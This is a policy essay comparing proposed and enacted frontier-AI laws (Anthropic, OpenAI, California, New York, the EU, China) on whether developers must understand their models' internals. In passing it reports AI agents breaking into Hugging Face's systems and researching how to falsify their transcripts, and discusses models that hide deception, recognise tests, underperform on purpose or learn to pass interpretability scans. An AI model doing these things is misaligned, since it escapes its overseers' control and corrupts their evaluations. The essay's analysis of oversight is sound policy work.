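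Approving uses one by one would also fail to cover the harm a model can cause before anyone has put it to an approved use. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running a benchmark at OpenAI. For models that anyone can download, Konrad and colleagues would place the duties on whoever builds them into an important service. This could work for hospitals, but not for criminals, who would not apply for approval.

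Manufacturers have occasionally designed ordinary products to cheat on tests too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the software, which supports monitoring products in real use. But a few road trips were enough only because the cars polluted heavily in everyday driving. A deceptive AI model that waited for one rare opportunity could behave perfectly under monitoring until then.

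## What AI companies propose instead of a mandate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks building powerful AI that nobody understands is dangerous, but he has opposed a law that would require companies to understand it. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he predicted that AI systems could match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

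Amodei blamed several problems on the opacity of models. Developers can find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards only by trying prompts. He wrote that looking for deception by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted a test closer to a medical scan, with a high probability of finding deceit, power-seeking and weak safeguards before release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

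But he thought it made no sense to mandate such scans "at least at this stage", because nobody could say what the law should ask companies to do. He wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Every company would have failed a legal requirement for a full catalogue, since Anthropic had perhaps 3% of one, and lawmakers who settled for a partial catalogue would have had to specify which part mattered for safety.

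He proposed three other measures. Companies would have to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and outsiders could see who was behaving responsibly. More researchers would work on interpretability, whether in companies, at universities or independently. Governments would restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years. Democracies could then use part of that lead to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems.

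### Whether Amodei's two positions fit together

A company can consistently want safety inspections of its models and oppose a law that requires them before the tools exist. Amodei's dates are harder to reconcile. If progress continued on its 2025 trajectory, he would bet strongly on a mature scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought the systems that most needed scanning could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier. A two-year lead would not cover that gap, even if democracies used all of it.

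The essay and Anthropic's 2027 target were both meant to speed up research, which could narrow the gap. But by December 2026, the company still did not treat its interpretability tools as a main defence.

Spending a lead also requires somebody to slow down. In a footnote, Amodei doubted that even companies within democracies would do so, and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. His plan therefore depended on early interpretability results persuading companies to wait for the rest. If those results came late, none of his three measures would have stopped a company from releasing a powerful model it did not understand. In 2026 he partly addressed this gap by calling for slower progress in AI capabilities.

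Another of Amodei's footnotes contains a better argument against a simple mandate, although he did not use it that way. Researchers usually keep some data out of training so they can test a model on it fairly. Amodei wanted developers to treat interpretability with the same care, because a model trained to look good on an interpretability scan may learn to pass without becoming safer. Even repeatedly using the results to adjust training makes the scan less reliable.

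A legal pass mark would give companies a strong reason to keep adjusting a model's training until it passes. If a scan finds signs of deception, a company could change the training and scan again until, say, the twentieth version passes. That version may no longer be deceptive, or it may be deceptive in a way the scan misses. A regulator could reduce the problem by having an independent evaluator hold back one scan for the final version, but a rule that required only a clean result would make that result less trustworthy.

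### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks to cybersecurity were real, and called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outside testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release. He did not ask for an equivalent of the aviation rule that engineers trace critical aircraft code back to requirements, and the essay does not mention interpretability.

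Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would place the duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Developers would publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. The risk report would cover publicly available models and any substantially riskier ones used internally. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Developers would also report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and pay penalties if they misled it.

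Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when stakes are high.

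Anthropic offers several options for blocking a model and does not choose between them. In its main design, the agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

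The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests that, to guard against abuse, a legislature could, for example, make the agency go to court or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

The framework does not mention interpretability, even as a recommendation. It also leaves out the disclosure that Amodei had wanted in 2025. Developers would have to describe their standards, capability evaluations and safeguards, but they could choose whether to mention any work on their models' internals. Anthropic's list of research for governments to fund includes formal verification to improve cybersecurity, but no research on how AI models work.

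An evaluator worried about deception might still demand internal evidence under the third violation, which concerns inadequate access, by arguing that prompts and answers were not enough. The developer could reply that it promised access to its models in the framework, with no mention of weights or activations.

An evaluator with good access might conclude that it could not tell whether a model was deceptive. That would not count as finding a significant risk, so the fourth violation would probably not apply. Under Wasil and colleagues' affirmative safety scheme, the same conclusion could keep the model off the market.

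### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

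The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court before suspending a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

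The draft would largely reverse Stuart Russell's principle that ignorance should count against the developer, because the less anyone understood about a model, the harder it would be to block. If an evaluator discovered that a model recognises tests and conceals this, but could not say how it would behave outside them, Commerce would struggle to convince a judge that more than 50 deaths were imminent. A developer might even have a reason to avoid examining its model's internals too closely, since any alarming findings could help the government in court.

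Critics objected to the draft on other grounds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had suggested in its framework that ratings and random assignment could address this danger.

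The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim did credit Anthropic with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and containment failures.

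In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, the Chinese journalist 陈 (2026) observed that no publicly disclosed AI incident had been serious enough to meet the threshold. This test is slightly unfair, because a court would also consider what might happen next. Still, the observation suggests that even a string of smaller incidents might not be enough for Commerce to win.

The backlash put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated parts of the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. In answers quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to give states a larger role, including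 in setting standards for evaluators. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino defended the role of the courts, saying the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. But he said the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use the power, and he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that this comparison supports a stronger power than the one in the draft, because a judge can issue a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, since some AI disasters would be irreversible.

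Anthropic had its own reasons to fear an overbearing government. When it published the framework, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk and was preparing to go public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but thought the draft put the company's business interests first.

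Amodei has since suggested going further than the framework, for example by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Cimino said some of these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Terry (2026) wrote on 1 December in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### OpenAI's blueprint and Google DeepMind

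OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's framework. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

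Companies would also have to test for severe risks, including misalignment, and explain why any remaining risk was "appropriately managed". An outside auditor would check every year that they had followed the rules. OpenAI's list of duties does not include examining a model's internals or explaining how it works. A company could argue that it managed a risk well by restricting who could use the model, even if nobody knew why the model behaved as it did.

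| | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The developer and a qualified independent evaluator | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | CAISI before release, with separate private audits |
| What could stop a model | An agency or court, after one of four violations | A federal court, if the danger is imminent and large enough | No power to block |
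| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong, and narrowly | Several kinds overridden | Overridden where they cover the same risks |

Under the legal strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would build on what the states have enacted and then replace their separate rules with a national one. OpenAI's head of global affairs repeated the argument in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026).

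In a line-by-line critique with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the evaluations would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year on time and companies submitted 16 models, six could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. She also asks why Congress should build up an industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly.

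Khan's most useful point for the debate about interpretability is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants companies to track progress towards it and share their measurements with CAISI. It acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure recursive self-improvement, and proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies' help. A legislature could treat interpretability the same way, by requiring companies to report on it and asking an agency to work out the measurements. OpenAI proposed this for self-improvement even though the science is immature, so immature science cannot be a sufficient reason to leave interpretability out.

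Khan would object to doing this carelessly. A duty to monitor something cannot be enforced until there is a way to measure it, and whoever defines the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous. If companies supplied both the methods and the data, they would have a great deal of influence over their own regulation.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in a 2025 paper, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that "we still need significant investment in 'basic science'". Their statement supports funding the research, but it does not settle whether a law should require developers to use the results.

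### Paying for the research

Governments can encourage interpretability without requiring anything of developers. The FAS memo describes how the US could do this through its ordinary budget process. The White House's science council would name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national plan for AI research. The budget office could then tell agencies to align their spending with the plan, and Congress would provide the money. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA could offer grants, prizes and commitments to buy tools that do not yet exist.

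Government agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Officials with security clearances know about threats that a company may not, so they could help to attack a model to find its weaknesses. They might find that it reveals secrets memorised from its training data. Interpretability researchers would then try to find where the model stores these secrets and how to remove them without making it worse at other tasks.

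The third recommendation is for the government to prefer interpretable models when it buys AI for high-stakes work. An agency would count poor understanding of a model as part of its cost. For example, if an opaque model costs $10 million and a better understood one costs $11 million, the agency might add 15% to the first price for the risk and 2% to the second. The better understood model would then be cheaper, at $11.22 million against $11.5 million. If the agency added only 10% to the first price, the opaque model would be cheaper, at $11 million. Someone would have to choose these percentages, and FAS acknowledges that it is currently difficult to rank models by how interpretable they are.

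Funding suits an immature science better than a mandate does. If a grant supports a method that turns out to be useless, the government loses the money, whereas a bad legal requirement could make every company use that method for years. But funding cannot require developers to apply what researchers discover. A purchasing preference gives companies some incentive to do so, though a company that sells mainly to the public could ignore it. Funding might shorten the gap in Amodei's timetable, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model before the science was ready.

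### Self-interest and the fear of bad rules

Critics suspect that companies support duties they already fulfil. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic's own framework would require a risk report every six months, and the company had published reports in February and August 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that the most ambitious bills in state legislatures failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

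The journalist 陈 argues that established companies could adapt to Anthropic's proposed rules at the lowest cost, while newcomers would have to pay heavily to enter the market. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken this objection, because a new company could grow quite large before the rules applied to it.

Self-interest is also a weaker explanation for Anthropic's opposition to an interpretability mandate than it first appears. The company has one of the leading interpretability teams, and Amodei hoped the team's work would give it a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. A moderate mandate would probably have burdened its rivals more. A strict one would burden the company too, because Anthropic cannot currently show from a model's internals that the model is safe either.

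The companies' stronger argument is that early rules can lock in weak methods. Anthropic argued this in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. It wanted lawmakers to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing safety measures while the field was "still iterating to determine best practices", according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*.

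Amodei later said the company had seen the problem in its own safety policy. When it wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, he thought it very likely that minor items would take up 95% of the compliance work and that the list would omit some of the largest risks. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

Hubinger had warned against tying a standard to one technique for similar reasons. Amodei's 2025 essay described sparse autoencoders as the way past a major obstacle. But a law requiring every company to use them would have looked dated by 2026, when a tool that used no internal evidence outperformed them in *AuditBench*.

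This is a strong reason not to name a method in a statute, but a weaker reason to have no requirement at all, because Congress could set the aim and let an agency update the methods. Anthropic's framework allows for such updates, with yearly reviews of which developers the rules cover and agency rules to keep guidance current. By contrast, according to Hashim, the leaked draft would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the federal rules.

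An agency that could update its standards might use them against a company it disliked. CAIP's permits carry the same risk, which Anthropic wanted to guard against. A flexible requirement that developers understand their models would therefore need to limit the agency as well as developers, with safeguards such as published reasons for each change, equal treatment of comparable models and a quick appeal to a court.

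## Enacted frontier-AI laws in US states and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI models, but none of them requires a developer to explain how a model works before releasing it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. Some of the European duties come close to requiring an explanation, and so did the first draft of a 2024 California bill, which based a developer's obligations on whether it could rule out dangerous abilities.

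### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must:

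- publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and handles incidents
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

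A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting largely alone, or a model escaping human control.

The Act never uses the word "interpretability" and imposes no duty concerning how a model produces its behaviour. It defines a model's weights but otherwise treats them only as something people might steal or tamper with. A company that publishes a system card with the required summaries has complied, whether or not the card includes evidence from the model's internals.

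The framework is binding once a company publishes it. If a company promised to examine every model's activations before release, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure. A competitor that promised only behavioural tests would have no such duty, so the Act gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

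The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is another possible route to an understanding requirement, though it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tested its model only with prompts, announced that the model was not deceptive, and turned out to be wrong, a court might have to decide whether those tests were a reasonable basis for the announcement. This is one of the few provisions in the Act under which a developer's ignorance of its model could count against it, and it applies only if the developer chooses to make such a claim.

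### The explanations that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to explain their reasoning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, lists these duties among the amendments that the bill's author had accepted. They were gone by September, though other amendments survived, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers.

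| Subject | July 2025 version, as amended | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Decision to release a model | The company's reasoning, and the limits of its assessments | No duty to explain |
| Checks by outsiders | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No duty to state |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
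| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable unless a test was designed to provoke it | Also has to show a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The first two rows describe something like a short public safety case. A company could still have written one without studying its model's internals, for example by explaining that the model had failed at every stage of a simulated cyberattack. But readers could have seen where the company had assumed that the model did not recognise the test, which they are less likely to see in a summary of results.

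The narrower definition of an incident may matter for cases like the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Under the July 2025 wording, the break-in would probably have been a reportable loss of control if it had damaged property. The enacted law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in would have to qualify in another way. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, which could count as deceiving the developer, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

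Even when an incident qualifies, the developer's report to the state needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The developer does not have to find out why the model acted as it did, or preserve the model so that investigators can find out.

The quarterly reports on internal use have similar limits. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that officials receive summaries of the risks without the evaluation data behind them, and cannot verify the summaries independently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding disclosures such as how well a model recognises tests, whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors, and whether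 monitoring uses probes, which are simple tools that read activations. A company could disclose all of this without being able to explain its model.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that both houses passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not require developers to understand model internals, but a developer that knew little about its model might have struggled to defend releasing it.

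Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. During the negotiations, she proposed replacing the whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of Transformer's sources complained that SB 53 had been meant as a minimum standard for AI regulation and would now become the maximum.

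The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) removes the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its transparency and reporting duties repeat California's almost word for word, and none of them requires a developer to explain how its model works.

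Two of the differences from California could still matter for evidence about model internals. In their frameworks, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires only a description. A company that relied on activation monitors to catch misbehaviour might therefore have to explain how it used them, although it could redact trade secrets and security information. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, which informs the state sooner but leaves less time to investigate causes.

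New York also gave broad rulemaking powers to its Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The department could perhaps use these powers to make companies disclose what they know about their models' internals. It also supervises banks, so its staff should be familiar with reviews that examine the theory behind a model as well as its results. But the Act's transparency duties don't require them to review AI models in the same way.

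In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored RAISE, introduced a bill that would expand the department's role. The department would have to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). It would review the standards every year in light of new science and past incidents. The bill does not mention interpretability, but the department could add it to the standards as methods improved, without another statute.

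Illinois's SB 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier-AI rules up to June 2026, which describes the bill as recently approved. California and New York only require developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. An evaluator in Illinois might want access to a model's internals, but the duties that CSIS finds common to these laws are to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks, which a developer can do without explaining how its model works.

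### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". These include models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded California's threshold and about 15 more fell between the two thresholds.

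Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. The Act does not require these evaluations to examine the model's internals.

The EU AI Act's documentation rules come closer to requiring developers to explain a model's internals. A developer must describe the model's design and training, the reasons for its main design choices, what it is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Parameters include a model's weights, so read literally, the rule could require an account of what billions of numbers do. Nobody could write one, and "as applicable" leaves room for a general description of the architecture. The AI Office can request this documentation, but the developer does not have to prove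 to the office that it is complete before releasing the model.

The Act deals with explanation more directly where AI affects particular people. Its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, require systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs. Someone significantly harmed by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right resembles the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit and has the same limits.

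### The Code of Practice

The Act's provisions on frontier models are brief, so independent experts drew up a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in the details, which the EU published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains the most detailed official guidance on what evidence a frontier developer should collect.

The chapter lists ways to evaluate a model, including question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a fault). Most of these produce behavioural evidence. Evaluators should also reduce the risk of being deceived by a model that, for instance, performs below its ability.

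The Code requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, which can include its activations where appropriate. This is more than Anthropic offered in its Advanced AI Framework. An evaluator in Europe who suspected that a model recognised its tests could cite the Code when asking for access to the model's activations. But the developer could argue that such access was not appropriate for that evaluation, and the Code does not specify what an evaluator has to find in the activations.

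Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The report must state the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case and more demanding than the summaries California requires. A developer could still base the whole justification on tests, access controls and monitoring. Under the Code, it would have to revisit the justification after a material change, but Kwon and Casper note that developers themselves decide which changes are material.

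The Code also requires outside evaluation, but CSIS describes two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The first exception could be risky if similarity means similar test scores, because the copies of BERT had similar scores even though they worked differently.

The strongest requirement for an explanation applies after a serious incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer reporting one must analyse its root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them. Under California's SB 53, a company could report the same incident without giving a cause. The Code's examples of contributing factors are the inputs people used and any failures of the safeguards, so a developer could often complete the analysis without tracing the model's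 internal steps.

### Legal force and enforcement in Europe

The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show this another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Developers that do not sign must still evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but they do not have to follow the Code's rules on access or justification.

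The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, seek access to it, including its source code, and order a developer to withdraw it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to produce a convincing justification under the European rules, though neither jurisdiction requires them to explain the model.

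### Chinese rules

China's 2023 rules on generative AI use broader language about explanation. During an inspection, officials can require the provider of a public AI service to explain the source and scale of its training data, how people labelled the data, and the mechanism of its algorithm. Explaining the mechanism could be demanding if officials insisted on knowing how the trained model produces its answers, but a provider could also respond by describing the architecture and training method.

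Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China's 2024 technical standard for these assessments relies mainly on outputs. In one test, assessors ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Chinese officials can therefore demand more explanation than American ones, but the numerical pass mark applies to a model's behaviour.

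### SB 1047, from ruling out danger to taking care

State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its first draft centred on a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and possible later changes to the model.

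This wording put the burden on the developer, as Wasil and colleagues' affirmative safety proposal would. But making the determination only exempted a developer from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it was still allowed to train its model if it adopted safeguards such as a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down.

The bill also did not require the developer to understand the model. The developer could rely on a comparison, for example by showing that its new model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than an existing model known to lack hazardous capabilities. The bill barely addressed a model's inclinations. A developer might rule out that a model could design a weapon and still not know whether the model was honest.

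Wiener's later drafts renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and then dropped it. For a time, they instead required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024, after AI companies objected, the standard became "reasonable care", a familiar concept from negligence law.

Suppose a model passes every test, but its developer finds internal signs that it recognises when it is being tested. Under the first draft, the developer would lose the exemption because it could hardly rule out a hidden capability. Under the last draft, a court would ask what a careful developer would have done. If no developer could tell whether the model had a hidden capability, releasing it with good safeguards might be careful enough.

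However, reasonable care could become more demanding over time. If several companies adopted a reliable method for detecting deception, a developer that ignored it would look careless. The standard could have become a partial requirement to understand models without any change in the law, though perhaps only after a disaster led to a court case.

The final bill still went much further than SB 53. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required independent audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run.

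Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found California's SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### The reasons on record

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 mostly concerned its scope, rather than the difficulty of understanding a model. In the veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He wrote that any regulation should rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

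Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a better approach. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency about risks, safeguards and the safety cases that developers use to justify their decisions. It drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

The parallel with tobacco does not fit an opaque model very well. Compulsory disclosure could have exposed what tobacco companies knew and the public did not. An AI developer may not know whether its model is deceptive, and then it has nothing to disclose. The experts acknowledged that the value of transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have". They recommended assessment by outsiders, because developers alone could not fully understand the technology or its risks.

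The Assembly committee added independent audits to SB 53 for this reason. People commenting on the experts' draft report had warned that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The committee therefore delayed the audits until 2030 to give the profession time to grow. By September, the bill no longer included the audits or the duty to explain why the evidence supported a company's conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of the audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

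The same analysis quotes a letter supporting SB 53 in which Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. In response to the July draft, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups said they did not want companies tied to a technique just because it appeared in a published plan, especially if a better one became available. They also warned that detailed descriptions of security measures would help attackers.

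The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that vague rules could expose companies to liability for what a model might do rather than what it had demonstrably done. It also argued that planning for speculative harms would divert resources from addressing real ones and burden start-ups. This objection conflicts directly with affirmative safety.

Hochul raised a similar concern in her approval message, writing that RAISE would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Tech:NYC welcomed RAISE's similarity to California's law because it reduced the number of different rules companies had to follow (*Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, 2025).

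According to CSIS, representatives of national governments were reluctant to regulate frontier developers at all. European negotiators wrote the Act's duties broadly and left the details to the Code because generative AI was still new.

### What the record leaves to inference

These reasons explain why lawmakers dropped audits, release bans and detailed disclosures. They do not show that anyone considered and rejected a requirement to understand models, since none of the bills in California or New York contained one. The strongest version of SB 53, from July 2025, required developers to explain their evidence but not their models.

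Immature methods are probably a large part of the reason. California's legislators heard that outside evaluation was too undeveloped to require before 2030, and methods for explaining frontier models were even less settled. Amodei had said in April 2025 that a mandate would be premature. But immature methods cannot explain why the legislature also removed the duty to describe a company's reasoning and the limits of its assessments, since any developer could have met that duty with the knowledge it already had.

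The evidence, particularly the letters from Anthropic and the business groups, is also consistent with a wish to avoid favouring one technique. But a general duty for companies to report what they know about their models' internals would work with any method.

Cost to small developers is an even weaker explanation for the lack of an understanding requirement. SB 53 and RAISE already reserve most of their duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so lawmakers could have imposed the requirement on those companies alone. Concern about competition is a more plausible explanation. Newsom warned against curtailing innovation, and the Chamber of Progress predicted that developers might leave California. A strict requirement could have stopped the release of every frontier model, which would have been very costly for California because many of the leading companies are based there.

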